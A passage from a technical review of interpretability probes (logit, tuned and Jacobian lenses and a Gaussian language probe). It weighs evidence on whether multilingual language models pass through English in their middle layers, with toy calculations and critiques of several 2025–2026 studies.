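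The table gives their results for the ridge translators on 80 prompts. For the last column, they broke each token's vector into features that several tokens can share and checked whether the same feature contributed most to both top tokens.

| Layer of Qwen3.5-9B | English and Chinese lenses differ on the top token | Same leading feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 | 91% | 11% |
| 24 | 94% | 40% |
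| 26 | 78% | 60% |
| 29 | 24% | 72% |

At layer 26, the two columns add up to 138%, so the lenses returned different tokens from the same feature on at least 38% of the prompts. We would expect this if the hidden state encoded the meaning and the lens determined the language. But it doesn't show that the hidden state is independent of language, because a lens fitted to Chinese could also turn an English word in that state into "伦敦" ("London").

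Each lens was fitted to only 100 texts, far fewer than a standard tuned lens, so chance differences between the samples might explain some of the disagreement. He et al. checked this on another model, Ministral-3-8B, with Jacobian lenses. Two lenses fitted to different texts in the same language disagreed on 1 to 10% of prompts, depending on the layer, while an English and a Chinese lens disagreed on 64 to 100%. Chance therefore explains little of the disagreement, at least for that type of lens.

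The fitting text also changed which language a whole run seemed to pass through. For 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the most common script across the layers was Latin under the English Jacobian lens and Chinese under the Chinese one. The two lenses disagreed in this way less often when each was fitted on 300 texts. The logit lens needs no fitting text, but its assumption about the later layers is not neutral either.

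### Choosing the fitting text

How strongly a reading counts as evidence therefore depends on whether training the lens made that reading more or less likely. This table shows what that implies for a model translating French into Chinese.

| Fitting text | If the lens shows English | If the lens shows Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly English | Weak evidence of an English stage, since the lens may have added it | Good evidence that the state already favours Chinese |
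| Chinese | Good evidence of an English stage | Weak evidence against one, since training rewards this result |
| Many languages in equal shares | Fairly good evidence that the state does not yet clearly indicate Chinese | Evidence that the target language is decodable, but not that the model has chosen a word |
| The experiment's own prompts | Very good evidence of an English stage | Almost no evidence against one |
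| A third language, such as Russian | Good evidence of an English stage, since neither the fitting text nor the answer is English | Good evidence that the state already favours Chinese |

In the second row, the loss penalises any English that the lens leaves in place. If English still ranks first, an adjustment with millions of free parameters was not enough to remove it. If English does not rank first, the result is much less informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a lens would show English in 20% of models with a real English stage and in 2% of models without one. Seeing English would multiply the odds of a real stage by 10. Not seeing it would barely lower them, multiplying them by 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82.

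The objection still applies when the translator is fitted to a balanced mixture of English and Chinese. In the toy model, such a translator can subtract 1 from the language coordinate and add three times the note. English runs then decode as English and Chinese runs as Chinese, so "flower" disappears from the Chinese run as before. English should remain visible only where the state does not yet contain a usable note about the target language.

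A tuned lens removes English most easily when it is fitted to the experiment's own prompts, because every answer is in Chinese and the lens can fit them mostly with a constant bias. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) also used task prompts, but in a setting without this problem. It trained tuned lenses on one set of yes-or-no questions and tested them on others. Its conclusions did not differ significantly between the tuned and the logit lens, though it describes the check as exploratory and ran it only once.

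Fitting a lens to Russian does not directly bias it toward English or Chinese. If the model also passes through English when it writes Russian, the lens could still learn to convert English into Russian, so Russian output from the lens would not show whether the model had passed through English. English or Chinese output would be hard to attribute to the lens.

Most published tuned lenses belong in the first row. Belrose and colleagues fitted theirs to text like each model's training data where they could, and otherwise to the Pile, a mostly English collection. They used the Pile even for BLOOM, so their good results on that model are weak evidence of how well the lens works on French or Chinese. A lens fitted to Llama-2's own training mix would be no better, since the lens's entire training run would include only about 85,000 tokens of Chinese, or 340 per step. More recent work has begun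 to fit lenses to other languages, including Indian languages in *Indic-TunedLens* (2026).

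## Two later lenses: one fitted to Indian languages, one built from derivatives

Mihir Panchal and colleagues presented *Indic-TunedLens* in March 2026, at a workshop in Rabat on similar languages and dialects. They noted that Schut and colleagues' study of English in the middle layers covered no Indian languages. They argued that existing lenses work badly on these languages because of how the lenses decode the hidden states, not because the states lack the information. To address this, they fitted an ordinary tuned lens to different text.

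The lens reads Sarvam-1, a small 28-layer model optimised for Indian languages. The lens was fitted on text in ten Indian languages and English from Sangraha, a large text collection.

### One translator for eleven languages

According to the abstract, the lens learns shared maps and also adjusts hidden states for each target language. But the formula contains only the shared maps, so a Hindi state and a Tamil state at the same layer go through the same translator. The lens can treat them differently only if the states differ by language.

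The mixture is also very uneven. Nepali makes up more than half of the 174 million rows of text in the published table, and Panjabi makes up 1%. If training sampled the rows in these proportions, the shared translator learned mostly from Nepali.

Panchal and colleagues tested the lens on translated questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They used 215 to 277 questions in each of nine Indian languages and English. They mainly measured agreement, which is how often the lens's top token matches the top token of the model's final layer. In most of the Indian languages, the logit lens agrees with the model less than 2% of the time up to layer 15 and improves substantially only after layer 20. The new lens reaches 13% for English, 11% for Telugu and 10% for Gujarati at layer 1, then stays between 3% and 6% for Indian languages in layers 5 to 20.

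The paper describes these gains over the logit lens, in percentage points:

| Language | Rows of fitting text | Gain in agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nepali | 91.5 million | 4–6 points in layers 1–4 |
| English | 17.5 million | 6 points at layer 1, less in the middle layers |
| Hindi | 17.4 million | 4–6 points in layers 1–4 |
| Bengali | 11.5 million | 4–6 points in layers 1–4 |
| Malayalam | 6.4 million | spread out, extending into layers 5–15 |
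| Gujarati | 4.0 million | 2–4 points in layers 1–10 |
| Kannada | 3.6 million | 2–4 points in layers 1–10 |

Panchal and colleagues attribute the large early gains to the rich word endings of languages such as Bengali and Hindi, which they think the model analyses in its first layers. The amount of text used to fit the lens is a simpler explanation. The four languages with the largest early gains are also the four with the most such text, and one of them is English, which has few word endings.

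These numbers may be unreliable. Gujarati reaches 10% agreement at layer 1, a gain of 2 to 4 points, so the logit lens must already have reached 6 to 8%. That doesn't fit the figure of under 2% unless Gujarati is an exception. The paper also reports that the logit lens's agreement drops sharply at the final layer. By the paper's definition, agreement should be 100% there, because the logit lens at that layer is the model's output. The plots must therefore either measure something slightly different from the definition or contain an error.

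Early agreement may not involve any analysis of the text. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2026) examined a tuned lens for the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the layers, the lens's matrix left the states almost unchanged, and its advantage over the logit lens came from the bias vector alone. Such a lens makes much the same guess whatever the input. If the Sarvam-1 lens does this too, its early gains reflect which tokens are common and provide no evidence about word endings.

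### Does better agreement bear on the English stage?

Suppose Sarvam-1 is about to write पानी, the Hindi word for "water". If the new lens returns पानी at layer 12, agreement rises by the same amount whether the logit lens returned "water" or a comma there. Because agreement counts only matches, it can't distinguish a lens that removes a real English stage from one that replaces noise with a better guess.

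The tokens where the new lens disagrees with the final output, about 95% of them in layers 5 to 20, would be more informative. Most of the lens's fitting text is not English, so if it often predicted English words there, that would be fairly good evidence of an English stage. Latin-script words would be easy to spot, since the Indian languages in the test don't use the Latin alphabet. But some could be Hindi words spelled in Latin letters, which *RomanLens* found in other models, so counting the English ones would require a dictionary.

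Panchal and colleagues did not make this count. Their only evidence about the language of the tokens, and their only comparison with a standard tuned lens, is a pair of heatmaps for one Hindi question about measuring monopoly power. With the standard lens, the readings lean towards English and have high, irregular entropy. With the new lens, entropy falls more smoothly and the tokens are increasingly Hindi. They conclude that the standard lens fails to decode what the model encodes in Hindi, but a translator that learned to turn English into Hindi would produce the same heatmap.

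The results therefore show that the lens fits Sarvam-1 better than the logit lens does, but not whether the model passes through an English stage. Even a careful count might find less English in Sarvam-1 than in Llama-2, because Sarvam-1's developers built it for Indian languages.

A close match with the model's final output can even be a sign that a lens misses intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues compared three lenses on prompts where the model must work out an unstated intermediate word. The tuned lens matched the final output best but found the fewest intermediate words. The third lens found the most, though it matched the output less closely than the logit lens did through most of the network.

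### The Jacobian lens

That lens is the team's own invention, the Jacobian lens. It takes its name from the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. Here the entry in row i and column j gives the change in coordinate i of the final state per unit of a very small change in coordinate j of the state at layer l. The lens averages these matrices and applies the result before decoding:

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ at or after t

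Jacobian lens = U · Norm(Jₗhₗ)

The update rule for a transformer shows how this relates to the logit lens. The derivative across layer k is I + Fₖ′, where I is the identity matrix and Fₖ′ is the derivative of what the layer adds. For a single token position, with L layers numbered from 0, the derivative across all the remaining layers is a product:

(I + F′_L₋₁) · … · (I + F′ₗ₊₁) · (I + F′ₗ)

The logit lens replaces this product with the identity matrix I. The Jacobian lens keeps the product, including the effects that pass to later positions, and averages it over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to the model's training data. In the team's tests, the Jacobian lens beat the other two lenses even when it was averaged over only ten passages.

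Averaging over later positions matters because a hidden state can influence words that the model writes much later. In one test, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Midway through the word "crookedly", the Jacobian lens returned "orange" at several layers, although the next token was "edly". Keeping "orange" would not help a lens trained to predict the next token.

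Averaging over prompts removes effects specific to one context. The result is a list of words that a state tends to make the model output, now or later, across many contexts. A word such as "orange" can rank high even if the model never outputs it.

The Jacobian lens also has no bias vector. Any constant that the later layers add has a derivative of zero, so the lens can't default to an average prediction as a tuned lens can. A tuned lens can also use anything in the state that helps predict the output, whereas the derivative measures how the output changes when the state does.

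### Can it still skip the English?

The three-coordinate toy model shows that these differences do not fully remove the objection to the tuned lens. Suppose again that the later layers add twice the note ("answer in Chinese") to the language coordinate. The derivative of that step is 2 in every context, so the Jacobian lens also adds twice the note. It turns the middle state (2, 0, 1) into (2, 2, 1) and returns 98% "花", just like the tuned lens.

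If the later layers respond to the note in only one of every 20 passages used for the average, the average derivative is 0.1 instead of 2. The lens then reads (2, 0.1, 1), which gives 85% "flower" and 15% "花". An average over Chinese passages, in which the layers always respond, would give 98% "花" for the same hidden state.

This could explain why the language of He and colleagues' Jacobian lens readings matched that of the text used to fit the lens. Gurnee and colleagues varied the number of passages and the positions they averaged over, but report no comparison between languages. If their passages were mostly English, as is likely for text resembling training data, the average may favour English words.

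### What the lens returns for Chinese and French

The paper offers little evidence on language because it is mainly about other topics. Its most detailed example is a single Chinese prompt that asks Sonnet 4.5 for the opposite of 小 ("small"). The model answers 大 ("big"). In intermediate layers, the Jacobian lens returns "big", "bigger" and the word "Chinese" alongside the Chinese answer. The logit lens shows a similar sequence, from "opposite" to "big" or "large" and then the answer. The tuned lens goes straight to the answer, and "big" appears only at lower ranks in some layers.

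English therefore still appears after correcting for how coordinates change between layers, at least on this prompt. This makes it less likely that English appears in the logit lens only because the lens uses the wrong coordinates, although the text used to fit the correction could still bias it towards English.

The researchers then tested whether these readings mattered for the answer. They swapped the hidden state's components along the vectors for "big" and "long", leaving the part orthogonal to both vectors unchanged, and did the same for "bigger" and "longer". The model's answer changed from 大, Chinese for "big", to 长, Chinese for "long". Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model "in some sense" thinks in English in its intermediate layers.

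The exchange shows that these directions influence the answer. Both an English pivot and shared concepts would produce this effect, because the vector for "big" may point towards the concept of bigness rather than the English word. Repeating the exchange at each layer with the vectors for 大 and 长 would show whether the English vectors have any special role.

Another example from the paper shows that a token's language can be weak evidence of the language a model is working in. When Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results in English, the Jacobian lens returned "fake", "injection" and "fraud", but also the Chinese character for "fake". The character more likely appeared because its vector lies close to the same concept than because Claude was translating the results into Chinese. "Big" could appear on a Chinese prompt for the same reason.

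The clearest sign of shared concepts comes from the features of a transcoder. Each feature has an input direction that activates it and an output direction that it adds to the state. Decoding both directions with the Jacobian lens gives a description of a feature without running any prompt. The paper shows three that help to produce French words:

| Concept | Some of the words decoded from the input | Decoded from the output |
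| --- | --- | --- |
| Water | *water*, *água*, *eau*, *aigua*, and French words such as *avec* and *dans* | *eau* and fragments beginning "ea" |
| Love | *love*, *amor*, *ljub*, and French words such as *qui* and *avec* | "am", the start of *amour*, in several scripts |
| Game | *game*, *play*, *spiel*, and common French words | "j", the start of *jeu*, in several scripts |

Each feature appears to combine a concept with a sign that the text is French, and then begin the French word. If the model translated from finished English words, we would expect the input to favour English more clearly. But the lens vectors for "water" and *água* may be so similar that an English word in the state would make both appear. These are also three chosen examples, so they don't show how common such features are.

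### Naming a language and writing in it

In a test with eight passages, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the vector for the passage's language with that of another language. In one case, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Sonnet 4.5 processed questions about a Spanish passage. The model then identified the passage as French, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language, and gave *Bonjour* instead of *Hola* as its word for "hello". But it could still continue the passage in fluent Spanish and detect a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text.

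The results were similar across all eight passages. The model's answers to direct questions changed in almost every trial, but its ability to continue the text and spot the foreign sentence was largely unaffected, even though the language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in every task. The model therefore doesn't seem to need the name of a language to write in it. Another explanation is that the researchers changed only the question, so the model could still pick up the language from the unaltered passage.

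The result also complicates the antonym example, where Gurnee and colleagues suggest that "Chinese" appears in the readings because the model represents the language it should translate its answer into. Such a label can determine the language of a requested word, as the change from *Hola* to *Bonjour* shows, but the Spanish continuations stayed in Spanish, so it doesn't always determine the output language. Replacing "Chinese" with "French" in the antonym prompt would show whether the label determines the output language there.

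### Translation scores and open models

Two broader results in the paper involve several languages, but the text gives no scores for either. In one, the researchers removed the ten most active Jacobian lens vectors at each position, except those for tokens the model was already likely to write next. Sonnet 4.5 then translated much worse than Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, but its multiple-choice answers barely changed. Translation clearly depends on something in these vectors. But the researchers removed them regardless of language, and summaries and trivia answers also got worse, so the test gives little evidence about English in particular.

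The other result comes from the multilingual prompts in the comparison of the three lenses. On these, the Jacobian lens found the expected intermediate word substantially more often than the logit lens did. If the expected word was always English, as the antonym example suggests, then only English words counted as correct, and the score can't be used to test whether English is the right reading.

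The team released its code, and anyone can try the lens on open models through the website Neuronpedia. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on Gemma-3-4b, an open model with 34 layers. For an English prompt about the animal that spins webs, the Jacobian lens returned "Spiders" from layer 21, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This supports the claim that the Jacobian lens finds concepts earlier, but it doesn't support any claim about language. He and colleagues' tests on Qwen3.5-9B are more relevant here because they used Chinese prompts.

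Gurnee and colleagues also describe a case where the lens failed to confirm a claim about language. Claude Opus 4.6 had replied in Russian to an English message from someone drinking vodka late at night. According to another tool, which describes hidden states in sentences, the model represented the user as Russian even before the word "vodka". An AI agent that checked this with the Jacobian lens found no specifically Russian tokens that early, only translations of the message's concepts into several languages. It scored 6.0 out of 10 on the three claims about this conversation, while an agent using the other tool scored 9.9. But the answer key was based on the other tool's output, so the Jacobian lens may have missed a real signal, or the other tool may have described one that wasn't there. The agent using the Jacobian lens also saw only one layer and the top 25 tokens at each position it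 checked.

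## Three probes applied to the same hidden states

The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens all use the unembedding matrix, so a bias toward English in that matrix can affect all three. Bayazit and colleagues compare the logit lens and the tuned lens with a geometric probe, which assigns a language to a hidden state without decoding any words. Their study covers up to 12 models and 27 languages. On the same hidden states, the logit lens often returns English where the geometric probe returns the language of the text.

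### The geometric probe

The geometric probe compares a state with the states that text in each language usually produces. To build it, Bayazit and colleagues run at most 100 prompts per language through a model and record the hidden states at every layer. For each language and layer they fit a Gaussian, which is a bell curve in many dimensions. Its centre is the average state for that language, and its width in each dimension shows how much the states vary. The probe then compares the heights of these curves at a new state h:

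P(language | h) = N(h; language) / sum of N(h; m) over all candidate languages m

N(h; language) is the height of that language's curve at h. Suppose h has one dimension and averages 1 for French text and −1 for English text, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. At 0.5 the French curve is 2.7 times as high as the English one, so the probe gives French a probability of 73%. With more dimensions the ratios multiply, because the curves include no correlations between dimensions. If 100 dimensions each favour French by a factor of only 1.1, the combined factor is almost 14,000. The probe can therefore be nearly certain even though each dimension is only weak evidence of the language.

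The idea comes from Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, who tested it on nine languages in two small multilingual models, mGPT and BLOOM. They measured the average probability each language received for tokens from the other eight. In the first and last layers this average was close to zero, so the languages were easy to tell apart. In the middle layers most languages received around 10%, and English received no more than the rest. Shani and Basirat conclude that no single language mediates between the others, and that each one dominates about 10% of the others' tokens.

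A simpler explanation for the 10% is that the probe spread its probability almost evenly across the nine languages. A completely even split would give each language 11%. At layer 9 of mGPT, the nine scores add up to 0.97. They would add up to 1 if the split were completely even and to 0 if the probe always recognised the language with certainty. The scores therefore don't show that another language controls a tenth of the tokens. The probe's first choice was still informative, because it was correct for 41 to 93% of tokens across the middle layers, depending on the model and the language.

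### Pivot rate and agreement

Bayazit and colleagues also mostly use each probe's most probable language. They count a pivot when it differs from the language of the task, and the pivot rate is the share of prompts with a pivot. Agreement is the share of prompts on which two probes have the same most probable language. They also report dominance, the probability of that language.

Here is an invented case with four French prompts:

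| French prompt | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Geometric probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | English | French | French |
| 2 | English | French | French |
| 3 | French | French | Spanish |
| 4 | English | English | French |
| Pivot rate | 75% | 25% | 25% |

The tuned lens and the geometric probe have the same pivot rate, but their readings match on only two of the four prompts. The logit lens and geometric probe readings match on none. The Spanish reading counts as a pivot, as the English ones do, so a high pivot rate alone is not evidence of an English stage.

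The toy model with three coordinates shows how probes can disagree about a single state without any of them making a mistake. Take the middle state (2, 0.5, 1), which leans slightly towards Chinese:

- The logit lens gives "flower" 62%.
- A tuned lens that adds twice the third coordinate to the second turns the state into (2, 2.5, 1) and gives "花" more than 99%.
- For the geometric probe, suppose that the language coordinate at this layer averages −0.5 for English text and 0.5 for Chinese text, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The probe gives Chinese 88%.

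The logit lens finds the word nearest to a hidden state, the tuned lens predicts from that state what the model will output, and the geometric probe identifies the kind of text that usually produces such a state.

### Known answers in Llama-2, Aya-23 and Apertus

Before comparing the probes, Bayazit and colleagues repeat the single-word tests with the logit lens and the first-token score that Wendler and colleagues used on Llama-2. They add Aya-23 and Apertus, an open model built for many languages. The copy and cloze tasks each have 414 prompts across six languages, and the translation task has 16,146 prompts with nine target languages. These totals equal 6 × 69 and 9 × 26 × 69, which suggests that the test uses only 69 concepts, translated into each target from the 26 other languages. If so, the evidence is weaker than the number of prompts implies.

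| Model | Accuracy on exam questions in 44 language groups | Bits per byte on text in 27 languages (lower is better) | English in the translation task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 27.7% | 1.22 | stays relatively high across layers |
| Aya-23-8B | 40.1% | 1.26 | weaker |
| Apertus-8B | 53.1% | 0.97 | weaker still, and the target language rises earlier |

The researchers rank the models by exam accuracy, on which Llama-2 barely beats the much older GPT-2 (26.2%). Llama-2 is slightly ahead of Aya in the third column, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. Instruction tuning may explain the reversal, since Aya is instruction-tuned and the instruction-tuned versions of Apertus, Llama-3.1 and EuroLLM predict ordinary text worse than their base versions. Apertus is the most multilingual of the three on both measures.

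In all three models, the logit lens shows little language signal in the early layers, as in the original study. Copying gives the clearest signal in the late layers, since the word is already in the prompt. Cloze sentences give lower peaks and more competing languages, especially in Llama-2 and Aya.

The main translation results exclude prompts that translate from or into English, so the English found in Llama-2's hidden states does not come from an English word in the prompt. For Aya, these results fill a gap left by *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, which plotted only translations from English.

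All three models are tested with the same probe, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the absolute level of English in any one. It is still not fully reliable, because each model has its own vocabulary and unembedding matrix, and so possibly its own bias. Llama-2 may also retain English alternatives simply because it hasn't learned some of the foreign words.

The team's summary charts have a further problem: they rescale the first-token scores so that the candidate languages add up to 100%. When the lens spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary, the raw scores are too small to matter, but if eight tokens can begin the English word and only two can begin the Chinese one, rescaling gives English 80%. This could raise the English share in the charts wherever a model's middle layers give little probability to the answer in any language. The curves for individual layers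 avoid the problem because they use the raw scores.

### Scoring text that has no known answer

Bayazit and colleagues compared all three probes on 882 questions from INCLUDE, a multilingual exam that tests regional knowledge. The questions are in ten languages other than English and cover the social sciences, the arts and humanities, and science and technology. They read the hidden states at five positions starting from the middle of each prompt, where the next word could be almost anything.

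Because there is no correct word to look for, the researchers use each lens to generate a short continuation from a given layer, and a classifier identifies its language. In one version, they always take the lens's top token. In the other, they sample five continuations, drawing each token from the smallest set of tokens that together hold 90% of the probability, and average the results.

The classifier, *GlotLID* (Kargaran, Imani and colleagues, 2023), recognises 1,665 languages, but its developers list closely related languages and noisy text among the difficulties. *Language Defaults Before Content* also warns that language identification can fail on short outputs in closely related languages, so it also counts letters that only one of the languages uses, such as the Norwegian æ and ø. Confusing Portuguese with Galician would not create an apparent English stage, but noise might. A middle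 layer can produce strings that belong to no language, and Bayazit and colleagues rescale GlotLID's scores so that those for their candidate languages add up to 100%. If the classifier gave a meaningless string 4% English, 1% French and 95% languages outside the list, rescaling would raise the English score to 80%.

Generating several tokens could also turn a hidden state's slight preference for English into a continuation entirely in English. If each token is added to the text before the lens produces the next, as in ordinary text generation, one English word makes further English words more likely.

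For the tuned lens, the team fitted translators on FineWeb2, a collection of web text in many languages. They rotated through 27 languages, taking the same number of windows from each, with up to 2,048 tokens per window. They trained for at most 1,000 steps, with small penalties that kept the translators close to the identity matrix and a zero bias. Only about 4% of the fitting text was English, so the lens was unlikely to add English to its readings of a French prompt.

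### English under one probe, the task's language under two

On the exam questions, sampled continuations from the logit lens are English much more often than the single-word tests would suggest, and in some models they are hard to interpret. The tuned lens moves probability to the language of the prompt. The geometric probe also favours that language and gives English less probability than the logit lens does. The geometric probe and the logit lens differ most clearly between 50% and 75% of the way through the network, and the difference is largest for moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1. In Apertus, both probes give English little probability in the late layers.

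Bayazit and colleagues think the tuned lens may partly replace what is in the middle layers with the language of the final output, an objection Wendler and colleagues also raised. If so, the tuned lens adds little independent support to the geometric probe's result, because it would favour the task's language whether or not the model goes through an English stage.

The geometric probe does not simply return the language of the prompt everywhere. Its behaviour across the layers differs between models:

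| Model | Dominance of the first choice | Pivots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | drops sharply near the start, recovers in the middle to late layers | to English and to other languages |
| Aya-23-8B | drops sharply near the start, recovers in the middle to late layers | a marked but temporary rise in pivots to English |
| Apertus-8B | low until it rises in the late layers | almost all to languages other than English |
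| OLMo-2-7B | high in nearly every layer | few confident ones, in a separate test on sentences |

The pivots to English in Llama-2 and Aya matter because the geometric probe does not use the unembedding matrix, so a biased readout can't produce them. On these non-English questions, some hidden states lie closer to those of English text than to those of text in the question's own language. But a pivot counts even if English is only slightly more probable than the next language, and the early drop in dominance shows that the probe's classifications are often uncertain. For its analysis of training, the team counts only pivots with a probability of at least 60%. Applying the same threshold to Aya would show whether its English pivots are more than near-ties.

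### Why a geometric probe could miss an English stage

Each Gaussian describes the states that text in one language produces at a given layer. If French text passes through English words at layer 20, the French Gaussian for that layer describes states from that process, so a new French state will fit it well.

Suppose that Chinese text in the toy model does pass through English words, so that its language coordinate averages −0.9 in the middle layers, while English text averages −1. Both averages are far on the English side. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the geometric probe gives the state (2, −0.9, 1) an 88% probability of being Chinese, although the logit lens gives "flower" 99%. The probe can identify Chinese from a small, consistent trace of the input, so it shares the weakness of a tuned lens fitted to the target language. Not detecting English with this probe is therefore only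 weak evidence that English is absent from a model.

The exam questions also can't show whether a probe is tracking the input language or the output language, because the two are the same. Translation prompts could, because the two languages differ. If the geometric probe returned French until the last few layers of a French-to-Chinese translation, it would be tracking the input, and its disagreement with the logit lens would be expected. However, Bayazit and colleagues use only the first-token score on their translation prompts.

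Similar scripts or spellings can also make states look alike. In mGPT, Shani and Basirat's probe assigned 35% of Czech tokens to Hindi. The model seems very unlikely to be translating Czech into Hindi. Shani and Basirat found no linguistic reason for the result and suggest that the punctuation of Hindi's script may be involved. Many of the tokens that the probe assigned most strongly to another language were punctuation marks and proper nouns, and the English and French nouns among them were mostly cognates or loanwords. The non-English pivots in Apertus could have similar causes.

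Bayazit and colleagues partly checked the effect of script by adding six languages, chosen for their script or family, to a test on translated news and Wikipedia sentences. These included Urdu and Persian, which use the Arabic alphabet, and Marathi, which shares a script with Hindi. The curves kept much the same shape, as they did across exam subjects. But they average over all the prompts, so a large change for Arabic or Hindi alone might not show. The number of candidate languages matters more. With 21 candidates instead of 9, dominance is generally lower and pivot rates are higher, so pivot rates from studies with different candidate lists are not comparable.

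### When two directions hold almost all the variance

The most serious doubt is about how both teams simplify the states before using the Gaussians. They keep only the principal components (the directions of greatest variation) that together account for 98% of the variance. This works badly if a few directions vary enormously but carry no information about language.

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) tested 21 models on ten languages and found that this happens in many of them. It used a version of the same probe, counting the tokens that another language's Gaussian fitted better than the Gaussian of their own language. It compared this probe with a nearest-neighbour measure, which uses the full hidden state and scores how far the languages mix, from 0 (complete separation) to 1 (complete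 sharing).

| Model | Directions kept | Tokens that fit another language better | Mixing among nearest neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 2 | 90% | 0.63 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 2 | 79% | 0.40 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 1,702 | 3% | 0.44 |
| OPT-6.7B (mostly English) | 3,477 | 3% | 0.15 |

Random guessing among ten languages would give 90%. To find out what had happened to the language information, Holmström and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the language of a hidden state. In layers where the Gaussian probe found a lot of sharing, classifiers that saw only the retained directions did no better than chance, while those that saw only the discarded directions were right 96 to 99% of the time. The languages were therefore still distinct in the hidden states, but the probe had discarded the directions that distinguish them.

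The Gaussian probe makes the opposite error with XGLM, a multilingual model from Meta. It gives XGLM the same score as OPT, which was trained almost entirely on English. But XGLM's languages mix about as much as BLOOM's by the nearest-neighbour measure, and after training on tasks in English, XGLM also does much better than OPT on the same tasks in other languages.

These results suggest another explanation for one of Bayazit and colleagues' main findings, that the geometric probe shows languages mixing earlier in the network than the lenses do. The sharp drop in dominance near the start of Llama-2 and Aya could mean that the languages merge there, or that a few extreme coordinates, like those Belrose and colleagues found in Pythia 12B, appear and push the language information out of the retained 98% of the variance. In the second case, OLMo-2's steady confidence would mean only that its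 variance is spread over more directions. This remains a conjecture because Holmström and colleagues tested none of the models in Bayazit and colleagues' study, but counting the retained directions at each layer would settle it.

### Changes during training

If the probes measured the same property, their readings should at least change together during training. Bayazit and colleagues tested this on OLMo-2, which is trained mostly on English, and on Apertus, because the developers of both models publish intermediate checkpoints. They compared ten checkpoints of each model, from about 210 billion to 4 trillion training tokens.

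In OLMo-2, the geometric probe identifies languages with high confidence from the first checkpoint and finds few confident pivots. The logit lens continuations take the first 20 to 30% of the period the checkpoints cover to settle on clear languages, and their confident pivots are moderately common and slowly increase. The researchers suggest that English-centred training separates the languages early in the hidden states, while the path to the output stays biased towards English. The results fit a biased readout and an English stage equally well, since the geometric probe would still recognise the language of the text during an English stage.

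In Apertus, both probes change abruptly between about 20% and 40% of the period, and dominance in the late layers then reaches around 0.9. Only two of the ten checkpoints fall inside that interval, so the change may be more gradual than it looks. Most of the changes in both models occur in the late layers.

Agreement between the probes is low throughout and lowest in Apertus. This seems to conflict with the results on the exam questions, where the probes gave similar average probabilities for Apertus. The test sentences are different, and similar averages can also hide disagreement on individual prompts. For a Spanish prompt, one probe's top language may be Portuguese and the other's Indonesian, while both assign English almost no probability.

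### Base and instruction-tuned versions

The team expected instruction tuning to shift the readings towards English, because instruction data is often less multilingual than pretraining text. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1, EuroLLM and Apertus and found modest differences, much smaller than the effects of pretraining. Some models deviated in places, but there was no systematic shift towards English.

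This may not hold for small models. In the smallest BLOOM model (560 million parameters), Holmström and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised the share of tokens that fit another language better from 21% to 84% at its peak layer. The number of directions kept at that layer fell from 20 to 2, so much of the increase probably reflects the shape of the states rather than new sharing. The nearest-neighbour measure rose only from 0.25 to 0.37. In the 7.1-billion-parameter version, the shifts were modest.

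### Is the choice of probe part of the claim?

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that it is, and the results on the exam questions support them. The claim that Llama-3.1 works in English in its middle layers is true of the logit lens's continuations but not of the geometric probe's first choices, so it is incomplete without the name of the probe.

The results depend on the language of the text used to fit a probe as well as on the type of probe. He et al. fitted a Jacobian lens and a probe related to the tuned lens to the same kind of English text and applied both to the same states of Qwen3.5-9B. The top tokens differed on 92% of prompts at layer 21 and on 49% at layer 29. The study also compared Jacobian lenses fitted to English and to German, excluding words that look alike in the two languages. The results differed on 80% of prompts at layer 21, although the languages share an alphabet.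 Bayazit et al. expect that a different fitting text would shift their numbers without changing the overall trends, but this needs testing, at least for the tuned lens.

The researchers also describe the probes as showing complementary aspects of how a model handles languages, but the evidence for this is weaker. Two probes can disagree because they measure different things or because one of them is wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that the study has no ground truth to tell which. If the Gaussians have lost the directions that encode language, they fail to measure language identity in those layers.

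Researchers should be able to create a partial ground truth by training two small models to translate French into Chinese, giving only the first an extra objective that makes one middle layer predict the English word. A good probe would detect English at that layer in the first model but not in the second. The extra objective would need a readout separate from the unembedding matrix, since sharing that matrix would give the logit lens an unfair advantage.

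Comparisons of one probe across several models are more reliable, especially the one showing that English declines from Llama-2 to Aya to Apertus. But they cover a narrow range of model sizes, since all the models except GPT-2 and Mistral-Nemo have 7 to 9 billion parameters. They do not include the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, for which Wendler and colleagues described their three phases.

The study also includes no interventions, so it does not test what the later layers use. A hidden state may be closest to an English word while its geometry indicates that the text is French, and the later layers might use only one of these properties, or neither.

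## Changing the middle layers to test what they carry

A probe can find information in a hidden state that the model never uses. Suppose the toy model had a fourth coordinate that recorded the language of the input, and no later layer used it. A geometric probe could identify the language perfectly from that coordinate, but setting the coordinate to zero would leave every answer unchanged. Similarly, the logit lens could return "flower" from a middle layer even if no later layer used that information.

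An intervention tests what the middle layers carry by changing the hidden state partway through a run and letting the remaining layers finish. If the output changes, the remaining layers respond to something the researcher changed. But almost any large disturbance makes a model answer worse, so a lower score is weak evidence about what the state contains. A specific change that the researchers predicted, such as an answer in Italian instead of Chinese, is much harder to explain as damage.

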